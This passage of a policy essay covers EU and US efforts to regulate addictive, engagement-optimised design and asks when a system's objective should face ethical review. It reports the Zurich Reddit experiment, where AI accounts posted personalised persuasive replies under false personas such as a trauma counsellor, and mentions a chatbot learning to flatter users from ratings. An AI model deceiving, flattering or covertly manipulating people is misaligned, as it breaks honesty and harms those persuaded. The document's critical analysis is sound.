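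The evidence on switches mostly favours the critics. National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* reports that, according to an internal document, 1.8% of teenagers used Instagram's "Take a Break" feature. In July the Commission itself took the preliminary view that Meta should disable autoplay and infinite scroll by default, partly because users can easily dismiss Meta's time-management tools (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026)). Virkkunen can answer that the new proposal also covers streaming services, fitness apps and language courses, where a default ban would be harder to justify. People in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment also did use an app that let them limit their screen time, but the researchers had given them the app, which is different from leaving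 them to find a switch at the bottom of a settings menu.

Some of the proposal's rules ban a tactic whatever objective led a company to use it. Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) lists drip pricing and false claims about availability among the banned tactics. The ticket seller whose software moved the booking fee to the last screen would probably break the ban on drip pricing. A clinic whose vaccination chatbot invents a shortage of appointments would break the ban on false availability claims if the clinic counts as a trader. Neither the seller nor the clinic could defend itself by saying that no manager had approved the tactic.

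The rule on personalised prices is much narrower. It applies only if a price based on profiling is likely to harm a customer and the seller knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Ana, who pays more for her meal kit because she has a sick child and no car, might count as vulnerable. But the seller's software may predict only that she will pay \$36, and the rule may not cover a seller who doesn't know why.

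### When a rule reaches the ranking signal

The proposed KIDS Act is stricter because it protects minors. On social networks and video-sharing platforms, it would ban autoplay without effective breaks, certain notifications that call users back, and rewards for repeated use. It would also require these services to switch off "engagement-based signals" by default when recommending content to minors, and to offer minors a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, according to the National Law Review. The European Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs* describes an earlier, non-binding call for an outright ban on engagement-based recommendation for minors.

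This default comes closer to regulating the objective itself than anything else in the two European proposals. It would change the formula that ranks the posts a child sees, but perhaps not how staff choose between versions of that formula. If they chose whichever version kept children watching longest, the company would still be optimising for engagement. Regulators could cover this choice by treating it as part of the recommender system, if the final text allows it.

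The proposal's rule for chatbots is again based on effects. Article 14 would prohibit providers from simulating relationships with minors in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh's example is a companion chatbot that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells him it missed him, and promises always to be there. An inspector who read one conversation would find nothing to object to. Any harm would build up over months, but the provider would have to assess the risk before release. Roeingh also points out that Article 14 does not expressly address training, which is often where such behaviour comes from.

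Both proposals still need approval from the European Parliament and the Council, which can amend them. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that "addictive design" had never before appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text.

### Can an American court order a new algorithm?

Judge Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay \$567 million into a fund to repair the harm, including \$420 million for treatment. KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reports that he also required Meta to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, stop notifications to them overnight and during school days, and hide the like counts on their posts. He did not order changes to the algorithms, autoplay or infinite scroll.

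The judge identified optimising for engagement as the cause of the nuisance but allowed it to continue. His limits constrain the system without changing its objective, so a system that maximises engagement will make the permitted 90 hours a month as engaging as possible. That is three hours a day, the level above which the Surgeon General's advisory warned of higher risks.

The judge gave two main legal reasons for stopping there. The first is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Meta had argued that it barred the whole case. The judge disagreed because the state was challenging Meta's own features, not trying to hold it liable as the publisher of other people's posts. K.G.M. had avoided Section 230 in the same way. But the judge thought Section 230 did apply to an order to change the algorithm,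 because that would change which posts people see.

The second reason is the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's content moderation choices as protected expression. If choosing and arranging posts is like editing a newspaper, a judge can't tell Meta how to do it. This reasoning applies more clearly to the algorithm than to infinite scroll, which shows the same posts without a break between pages. The judge was also concerned that these changes would disadvantage Meta against its competitors.

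Edward Davila, a federal judge in California, had taken a different view the day before. California's SB 976 prohibits platforms from sending minors feeds based on their past behaviour unless a parent consents, and it limits a minor's default feed to one hour a day. Meta, TikTok and YouTube asked Davila to block these provisions while their challenge continued, and he refused because he thought they were unlikely to win. He wrote that a personalised feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes his example, in which a platform promotes cat videos because a model predicts that the user will watch them, not because its directors think cats are good. Banning posts about self-harm, by contrast, expresses a judgement about what is right.

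The two rulings differ partly because the judges faced different questions. Judge Davila was considering a law passed by a legislature, which sets out when platforms need consent but not how they must rank anything. Judge Biedscheid was deciding what to impose himself. He also declined to order age checks, writing that the solution lay with the legislature and the executive. The judges still seem to disagree about whether ranking posts by predicted engagement is speech.

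People choose the weights in a ranking formula, which is a problem for Judge Davila's otherwise attractive view. When Facebook weighted comments far above likes in the name of "meaningful social interactions", it was expressing an opinion about what matters. He could reply that a choice can involve values without sending anyone a message. But his reasoning would give a feed that ranks posts by civility or cross-group approval a stronger claim to protection than one that maximises time spent on it. That would let legislators restrict the objective that is hardest to defend morally, and it would encourage companies to describe every ranking formula as a statement of their values.

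Other courts may not follow him. He ruled only on whether to block the law temporarily, and the companies can appeal. Meta has also said it will appeal the New Mexico ruling, and the state's attorney general thinks that appeal could take months or years.

Meta agreed to much stricter terms elsewhere. On 26 August, in the second week of a trial in Oakland, it settled a case that 29 states had brought in 2023. It will pay about \$17 billion over ten years, although 30% of this depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar measures and making their own payments, according to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches \$17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Users under 18 get a two-hour daily limit and a lockout from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can remove. They can also choose a feed that isn't personalised. Atkins (2026) reports in *Meta Judge Quickly OKs \$17B Deal Over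 Social Media Harms* that the judge approved the deal the same day.

The settlement avoided the First Amendment question, because a company can agree to terms that a court might have no power to impose. It also did not change the default objective, since a teenager has to choose the other feed. Massachusetts, which joined the settlement, is still suing TikTok over addictive design, according to Boston 25 News' *Meta \$17B settlement targets youth social media use*.

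### Failure to assess the risk

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the serious risks their services create, including risks to users' physical and mental well-being. The platforms must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce those risks. A regulator can enforce the duty to assess risks without proving that anyone became addicted, by comparing what the company knew, or could easily have found out, with what it wrote in its assessment.

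In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). In July it said that Meta had disregarded similar data on minors' night-time use of Instagram and Facebook, and failed to consider how optimising reels and stories could lead to excessive use. In both cases it also said the existing safeguards were ineffective, because people dismiss the time-management tools and the parental controls take time and skill to set up.

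These findings are preliminary. The companies can examine the Commission's files and reply before it decides whether they broke the law. Computer Weekly's *European Commission TikTok's addictive design breaches EU law* reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". Meta said that the Commission had not properly considered its steps to protect teenagers. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, or about \$12 billion for Meta based on its 2025 revenue.

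Some lawyers doubt that the Act supports what the Commission is asking for. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta findings contestable and treats the findings as largely strategic and symbolic. An earlier analysis on Verfassungsblog (2026) noted that the press release on TikTok did not name the articles the company had allegedly breached. The findings were then still unpublished, so outsiders could not check the reasoning.

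The duty to assess risk is procedural, but the Commission also wants Meta to make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented", which comes close to asking for a different objective. It is unclear what would satisfy this. Meta could cut the weight on a minute of viewing from 0.5 to 0.4 and claim to have complied. The Commission could instead require a result, such as less use by minors after midnight, but Meta might then optimise for that metric and meet the target by moving compulsive viewing to the early evening.

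The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* reports that large technology companies argued during consultation on the Act that existing law already covers these harms. The two sets of findings partly support that argument. The DSA Observatory (2026), a research project at the University of Amsterdam, replies that the Digital Services Act does not address addictive design as such, and that its rules on risk and manipulative interfaces give consumers no concrete rights against a platform. A fitness app with a few million users also has no duty to assess these risks, even if its streaks encourage compulsive use.

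### What a company's own numbers can prove

A company's experiments are often the best evidence in these cases. Because the company assigns users to versions at random, its experiments can show that a notification caused extra use, which outsiders can rarely establish from correlations. They can also show that the company could have used a safer design without reducing activity, as Facebook's data did for the angry-face emoji. In a negligence case, such a result would undermine any claim that safety was too expensive.

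But most of these tests measure minutes and clicks, which are poor evidence about depression or sleep. The Commission's indicators are better because they are more directly related to the harm. For example, a thirteen-year-old watching videos at 3 a.m. on a school night is losing sleep, whatever her reasons.

Internal numbers damage a company most when they contradict what it has told the public. In March 2026, before the nuisance ruling, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay \$375 million for misrepresenting how safe its platforms were for young users. In Oakland, the states confronted Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, with his public statements promoting "Take a Break" and the document showing how few teenagers used it. To prove this kind of case, a state only has to show that the number contradicts the statement. The settlement now bars Meta from making misleading statements about its safety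 features, and the states can enforce that ban directly. A chatbot developer that says it doesn't optimise for time spent should expect that a court will one day compare that claim with its launch decisions.

A company that fears its internal research will be used as evidence may stop doing the research. Under a rule about purpose, the owners of the video service would have been in a stronger position if they had never commissioned the analyst's report. A company may also route studies through its lawyers, since courts generally protect communications made to get legal advice. Atkins reports that the judge in Oakland raised concerns about how Meta was handling this privilege.

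A foreseeability rule reduces that advantage, because an authority can ask what a competent company would have expected. Article 34 of the Digital Fairness Act proposal would also let a court or regulator demand evidence from a company of how a practice works and affects consumers. Refusing could count against the company, though the company could still protect its trade secrets, according to Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026).

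The KIDS Act proposal would go further and reverse the burden of proof, according to Mondaq's *EU KIDS Act Would Restrict Social Media Platforms' Access To Children*. The largest platforms would have to submit a plan to the Commission and an independent auditor showing that their services are safe by design. A platform that had never measured how long children watch at night would have little evidence to include in that plan.

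## When should the choice of an objective go to ethical review?

Most companies choose what their systems optimise for without consulting anyone outside, so the independent auditor in the KIDS Act proposal would be new to them. A university psychologist must usually get approval from an ethics committee before showing fifty students upsetting photographs, but a product manager can change what fifty million people see without any such approval.

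Ethical review means that people who don't stand to gain from a choice examine it before it is made, and can change or stop it. Many procedures called ethical review lack one of these features.

### What research ethics boards cover

American universities have institutional review boards (IRBs), which apply federal regulations known as the Common Rule. Michigan State University's *Defining Research with Human Subjects* gives the rule's definition of research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". The research must also involve interacting with a living person or using their identifiable private information, as UNC's *Human Subjects Research (HSR)* explains.

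A company that compares two notification schedules is investigating systematically, but it usually only wants to know which schedule suits its own app. Millersville University's *Does my project meet the Federal definition of research?* takes "generalizable knowledge" to mean findings that should add to a scholarly field. Assigning people at random doesn't by itself turn a product test into research. Even if a company plans to publish, the law may not require a board's approval unless the work has federal funding or falls under other regulations, according to *Exploring Ethics*, although journals typically ask for approval.

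University researchers can fall outside the rules too. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability* tested which advertisements on Meta's platforms led the most people in six countries to click through to COVID-19 vaccination sites. The University of Texas board exempted the study because Meta gave the researchers only totals. The University of California, Davis board decided that *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions*, which used Meta advertisements to change people's opinions, was not human research. Both projects may well have been harmless, but the Texas exemption depended on who could see the data, and a campaign for a worse cause could have met the same condition.

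Under the Common Rule (section 46.111), a board reviewing a study should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. A board reviewing an experiment on persuasive chatbots would therefore protect the few hundred participants but not consider what a company might later do with the most persuasive chatbot.

### Facebook's week of altered feeds

In July 2014, the journal *PNAS* published a formal warning about one of its own papers (Verma, *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, 2014). The paper, by Adam Kramer of Facebook and Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock of Cornell University, described an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users. For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some of the friends' posts that contained positive words in one group's feeds, and some that contained negative words in another's. Each such post had between a 10% and a 90% chance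 of being hidden on a given viewing, depending on the user. Comparison groups lost a similar proportion of posts at random.

People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. People who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite. The researchers concluded that emotions spread through a social network even when people don't meet. The average effect was tiny, but a few people who were already depressed could still have had a worse week.

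Nobody outside Facebook reviewed the experiment before it ran. Cornell's board decided it didn't need to, because Facebook had conducted the research and Hancock had seen only results, according to the university's statement in *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review*. The paper, however, credits both Cornell researchers with helping to design the study. Susan Fiske, who edited it for the journal, told Retraction Watch, a site that covers problems in scientific publishing, that the researchers' letter had claimed Cornell's approval for a "pre-existing dataset". The paper counted users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Verma noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the Common Rule, but he was concerned that it might not have fully respected the principles of consent and opting out.

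The outrage over Facebook's 2012 emotional contagion experiment centred on the lack of real consent and meaningful outside review, as Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* recounts. Those complaints were about the experiment, but the paper reporting it also describes it as one of Facebook's tests of what makes a feed engaging. People wrote 3.3% fewer words when Facebook hid positive posts and 0.3% fewer when it hid negative ones. A company that wanted people to write more would therefore have a reason to show them more emotional posts for years, and a consent form for the experiment would not have changed that objective.

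### Zurich's covert debaters

Members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users, post opinions and invite others to argue against them. A poster who finds a reply persuasive awards it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich joined these debates with AI accounts without telling anyone.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' draft, describes how language models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, another model ranked them in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner. In one version, the models also received guesses about the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the person's last 100 posts and comments. That version won a delta 18% of the time, compared with 17% for a version without the guesses, 9% for a version trained on past delta-winning comments, and 3% for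 human commenters.

In an experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit, some accounts pretended to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). In the instructions for guessing people's characteristics, the researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent (404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reprints the instructions).

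Unlike Facebook's experiment, this one did go to an ethics committee. A university spokeswoman told The Washington Post (2025) that the committee had considered a project of four studies on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political discussion, one of which involved chatbots in online forums. The committee called that study exceptionally challenging. 404 Media reports that it advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The committee's opinions were not binding, so the researchers were free to disregard this advice, and they did: they broke the forum's rules and informed participants only afterwards. They still wrote in their draft that the committee had approved the study.

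According to Notebookcheck, the forum's moderators also accused the researchers of showing the committee values-based arguments, then switching to personalised ones it hadn't seen. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but considered the risks minimal. The researchers maintained that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, and later decided not to publish.

In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst lists what she would have checked. The risks should be no greater than those of daily life, no other method should be able to answer the question, and the answer should be worth the loss of consent. The researchers should tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. They should also get permission from whoever looks after the community, as they would from a school.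 Hurst thinks posing as a trauma therapist would probably have kept the study from counting as low-risk, but adds that she might not have foreseen it.

The system searched 16 replies for the most persuasive, and a false life story is an obvious way to persuade someone if the objective doesn't penalise lying, even though nobody could have predicted that particular persona. The objective was also a poor match for the project's stated goal, because a reply can win a delta by moving a moderate towards an extreme, which does nothing to reduce polarisation. A committee that had asked what the system would maximise and what it was forbidden to do could have raised both problems before the first comment appeared. The researchers checked every comment for harm before posting it, but they still posted the ones with false personas.

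### Do people object to experiments or to what is in them?

Both scandals might suggest that people simply dislike being experimented on. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) tested this in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one study, people read about a hospital director who wants to prevent deadly infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. Each person rated one of three decisions from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5. Printing the precautions on every doctor's badge scored 3.93, and putting up posters in every room scored 4.35. A randomised experiment (an A/B test) comparing badges with posters scored 2.74.

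This is odd, because patients don't consent to any of the three. In the four experiments where the researchers analysed people's comments, 18% of those who read about an A/B test complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy. Meyer and colleagues worry that managers will respond by imposing untested policies on everyone, or by experimenting in secret.

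Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, reply that averages alone can create this effect. If 30% of diners can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, 30% have a reason to object to each dessert, but 60% have a reason to object to an experiment that assigns desserts at random. In one of the original studies, about teachers' well-being, 12% of participants objected to one policy, 28% to the other and 32% to the experiment. If no one disliked both policies, 40% would have had a reason to object to the experiment, so the 32% needs no special explanation. When Dietvorst and colleagues reanalysed seven of the nine scenarios, the experiments had an average rating of 3.48, and the policy each person liked less had an estimated average of 3.44. They think the hospital scenario has a different flaw, because only the director who runs an experiment knows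 of two safety measures and withholds one from each patient.

*Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020) then had the same people judge the policies and the experiment, and still found some who approved of both policies but opposed comparing them. However, the aversion doesn't seem to be general. Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* reports that researchers in Denmark found it only when they repeated one of the original studies exactly. In *The E-Word* (Zeidler, 2023), 75% of a representative German sample supported trying policies on a small scale first, and calling these trials "experiments" made no difference.

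Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that an organisation can make an objectionable experiment acceptable by removing the objectionable policy, a practical lesson that doesn't depend on which side is correct. If they are right, reviewers should spend most of their time on what a company proposes to do to people, and less on whether it assigns them at random.

### Reviewing the experiment or the objective?

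Suppose a video service tests a new notification schedule on 10,000 people for two weeks, or 140,000 person-days. The new schedule performs better, and the company uses it on 20 million people for two years, or 14.6 billion person-days. A board that reviewed only the experiment would have covered about one part in 100,000 of the exposure.

The objective has an even wider effect, because it determines which schedule wins. If the company picks winners by time spent, it will use the same rule to decide the next test and the several hundred after that, so one review of the rule covers all of them.

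Experiments may still need review even when the objective has been reviewed. What the Zurich researchers did to people would have needed review even if their system had served an excellent goal. Objectives are also abstract, and a committee that approves "help people find videos they value" may learn little about how the system will behave in practice. It seems best to review the objective together with its constraints, and to review an experiment separately only if it would deceive people, expose them to something the company would be unwilling to release, or test on people who can't refuse.

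Experiments can even protect people, since a company that never tests will impose its guesses on everyone. Pearson Education discovered this after it randomly gave students at different schools one of three versions of its mathematics and computing software, two with encouraging messages and one without. Critics condemned the test, although Meyer and colleagues know of nobody who had objected to the old software, which had no such messages. The students without encouragement attempted more problems. (Whether they learned more is a separate question, because attempts are only a proxy for learning.)

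### Existing procedures

Several procedures outside the research boards come closer to examining objectives.

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some users of high-risk AI systems to assess the systems' effects on fundamental rights before first use. The requirement covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it will affect, what harm it could do, and how people will oversee it and handle complaints. They must notify a regulator of the results but don't need its permission.

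Annex IV of the same Act more directly requires the maker of a high-risk system to document, among other things, "what the system is designed to optimise for". Regulators can demand this documentation, but the public can't read it, and nobody has to approve the objective. Neither duty applies yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending law, in force since July 2026, moved the duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

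Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire that federal departments complete before they automate all or part of an administrative decision. The score places the system on one of four levels, and higher levels require more outside scrutiny and more senior approval. Departments must publish the results and revise them when the system's function or scope changes. The questions touch on the goal by covering the reasons for automating, but they are mostly about risks and safeguards. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards gets 15% off its impact score, which would move a system scoring 55% from the third level to the second. A system with a badly chosen objective can therefore get less scrutiny because its safeguards score well.

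Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review covers the long-range effects that review boards should not consider under the Common Rule. Bernstein and colleagues described it in *PNAS* in 2021. Applicants for certain AI grants write a statement of how their research could harm society and what they will do about it, and a panel from several disciplines discusses it with them. They can't receive the money until they complete the process.

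Microsoft requires its staff to report a planned system if it could affect someone's legal position or life chances, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. The company's Office of Responsible AI then reviews these "sensitive uses".

Of these procedures, only Reward Reports, which Thomas Krendl Gilbert and colleagues proposed in 2022, centre on the objective. In a report, designers record what the system optimises, why they chose that, what they assumed and how they would notice a failure. They add an entry whenever they change something, so readers can see how the objective has changed.

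| Procedure | What starts it | Who decides | Does it examine the objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research board (Common Rule) | Research on identifiable people, mostly with federal funding | The board | No, only the study's risks and benefits |
| AI Act, Article 27 | First use of a high-risk system by certain organisations | The organisation itself | Indirectly, through its purpose and risks |
| AI Act, Annex IV | Putting a high-risk system on the market | Nobody; regulators may inspect the file | The maker records it |
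| Canada's assessment | Automating a federal administrative decision | Officials, at a rank that rises with the score | Partly, through the reasons for automating |
| Stanford's review | An application for certain grants | A faculty panel, which can hold up the money | It can, where the objective creates a risk to society |
| Microsoft's review | One of three kinds of serious harm | The company's own office | Case by case |
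| Reward Reports | The designers' own decision | Nobody | Yes |

The EU instead uses the number of users to decide which platforms are large enough to need a risk assessment. None of these procedures both requires a close look at the objective and gives an outsider the power to reject it.

### Do reviews change decisions?

The best evidence comes from Stanford's ethical review. In its first year, 58% of the researchers surveyed said that the review had influenced the design of their project, and all of them were willing to go through it again. The survey was small, so the true share could be from 37% to 77%. The researchers were also reporting on themselves to the people who ran the review, and "influenced" could mean as little as adding a paragraph.

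Companies report changes too. In 2022, Microsoft announced that it would stop offering general access to software marketed as able to read emotions from faces, partly because experts inside and outside the company saw no scientific consensus on what "emotions" are. Here a construct-validity objection helped take a product off general sale, but one case doesn't show how often Microsoft overrules its reviewers.

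In 2019, the AI ethics board of Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, advised against face recognition on the cameras, and the company agreed. In 2022, a majority of the board advised against a trial of Taser-carrying drones. Axon announced plans for such drones anyway, nine members resigned, and the company then paused the project. The board had no power to stop a project, but its members could embarrass the company by resigning. OpenAI's expert testers had even less influence over the April 2025 update, which the company released despite their misgivings.

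Canada publishes its questionnaires, but these can't reveal what a department would have built without one. A funder or a large company could find out by sending a random half of borderline proposals to review and comparing what became of them. (Anyone who objects to that experiment would presumably accept reviewing all of them or none.)

### Seven triggers

The cases suggest seven reasons to send an objective to review. Each is something that staff can check in an afternoon.

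1. Vulnerable people. Many of those affected are children, or are ill, in debt or lonely. They are less able to notice a bad objective or to protect themselves from it.
2. Conflict of interest. The organisation gains when the metric rises even if the person affected loses, as with an adviser's commission.
3. Hidden influence. The system works partly through things people don't know about, such as undisclosed AI authors or profiles of their weaknesses.
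4. No exit. People can't leave without a serious loss, because a school, an employer or a court chose the system for them, or because everyone they know is on it.
5. A weakly validated metric. Nobody has tested whether changes that raise the metric also serve the goal. A correlation isn't enough, as the heart drugs showed.
6. High optimisation pressure. The system tries thousands of options, or adapts to each person, so it will find whatever flaws the metric has.
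7. A changed objective. The organisation has replaced the metric, altered its weight or begun using an approved system for a new purpose.

A weak metric and strong optimisation make failure more likely, but this matters little if the system is only choosing the colour of a button. They should lead to ethical review only if one of the first four conditions also holds. If the objective changes, someone outside the team should always recheck the other conditions, because any earlier approval was for a different objective. The Zurich experiment met at least three of the conditions when the committee first saw it: it relied on people not knowing that the authors were AI, used a metric nobody had tested against polarisation, and picked the best of 16 replies. If the moderators are right, it later met a fourth.

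These triggers determine only whether a review takes place. The reviewers still have to judge whether the objective is morally objectionable and whether the metric is a valid measure of the goal, and they should treat these as separate questions.

### A tutoring app switches to daily use

A company makes a mathematics app for children aged 11 to 14, and many schools set homework on it. Its software picks exercises, rewards and reminders to increase how much the children improve between a test in September and one in January. The product team finds this slow because results arrive only once a term, so it proposes to maximise daily use instead. Pupils who use the app more often also improve more, and schools renew their subscriptions when use is high.

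Almost every trigger for review applies. The users are children, and those whose school sets homework on the app can't stop using it. The company earns more when they use the app more, whether or not they learn. Keen pupils both practise more and improve more, so the correlation between practice and improvement doesn't show that pushing a reluctant pupil to open the app will teach him anything. The software tests hundreds of reminders a week, and the objective is new. It is less clear whether the influence is hidden, because a child can see that the app counts her streak of consecutive days but probably doesn't know that it chose her reminders by testing them on thousands of other children.

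Existing procedures would mostly miss the change. The team is improving a product, so it isn't doing research under the Common Rule. In Europe, an app that schools use to evaluate pupils' learning and steer what they study next would probably count as high-risk, and from December 2027 the company would have to record its new objective in a file. A state school would have to do an Article 27 assessment before first using the app. After that, it would have to update the assessment only if it considered that something in it had changed, and the company might never mention the new objective. If parents buy the app for use at home, probably neither duty applies.

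Suppose the switch does go to a review panel, which asks for a trial of three versions. (The figures are invented, and pupils who stop using the app are assumed to gain nothing.)

| Version | Still using it in January | Gain among those pupils | Gain averaged over all who started | Days used a month, over all who started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, difficult exercises | 50% | 8 points | 4.0 points | 5 |
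| Easy quizzes with streaks | 90% | 4 points | 3.6 points | 16 |
| Difficult exercises in short sessions | 75% | 7 points | 5.3 points | 9 |

If the app were optimised for daily use, it would choose the easy quizzes, which teach the least. But the team was right that an app half the pupils abandon isn't much good either. If the old metric covered only pupils who sat both tests and were still using the app, it excluded those who had given up, and the app would choose the long exercises. The panel could require the company to use the average over everyone who started, in which case the app would choose the short sessions.

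The panel could also let the team monitor daily use for early signs that pupils are losing interest, without letting the software maximise it. It might ban reminders after 8 p.m. and require the company to tell schools whenever the objective changes. If several trials later showed that changes which raise use also raise test gains, the panel could reconsider whether the software may maximise use. It would still have to decide whether the company may use a streak to make a twelve-year-old anxious about missing a day, because higher test scores wouldn't settle that question.

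### Cost, delay and rubber stamps

Researchers have long complained about ethics boards. *Science Is the Thing* (2025) argues that American boards have expanded their control beyond what anyone originally intended, even allowing for the abuses that led to their creation. A board for commercial objectives could expand in the same way, from reviewing children's feeds to reviewing the colour of buttons.

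Reviewing only changes of objective takes less staff time than reviewing every experiment. Suppose a company runs 1,000 experiments a year and changes an objective four times, and each review takes 40 hours. Reviewing every experiment would take 40,000 hours a year, or about twenty full-time employees, while reviewing only the changes of objective would take 160 hours. A small company with one product might need a review every other year. The triggers for review should have an end date, so that somebody has to argue for keeping any that have never led to a change.

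Delay can do harm when the new objective is better than the old one. If a hospital's software ranks patients by cost, sick people lose places every week that reviewers spend discussing a switch to ranking by health. Reviewers could let an urgent and reversible change start at once and examine it while it runs. This would not suit the tutoring app, where no change is urgent and the effects may not be reversible, since a habit can outlast the reminders that created it. A fixed deadline for the panel's answer would reassure the product team, but a missed deadline shouldn't count as approval.

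The more serious worry is that review will make bad objectives seem respectable. The Zurich researchers cited their committee's approval after disregarding its advice, and a company could do the same with a board that it appoints, pays and can ignore. This is a good reason to distrust boards that only advise. Publishing their advice would help prevent such misuse. If the Zurich committee had sent its three recommendations to the forum's moderators, the researchers could hardly have presented that advice as consent to a covert experiment.

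It also matters who sits on the review panel. *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media* argues for involving the people affected when judging such experiments. For the tutoring app, the schools could choose a teacher, two parents and some older pupils. They might be wrong about statistics, but they would know how a streak affects a child at bedtime. A company might object that outsiders will leak its plans. Confidentiality agreements can address this, as long as they don't cover the panel's verdict.

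A board that approves every proposal may be receiving only good ones, or it may be reviewing them carelessly. The company or its auditor can check by submitting an old proposal as if it were new, with the names removed. This could be a plan to train a chatbot on users' thumbs-up ratings and release it if people come back more often. If the board approves the plan without asking whether the chatbot would learn to flatter users, its other approvals are not good evidence that those proposals were sound.
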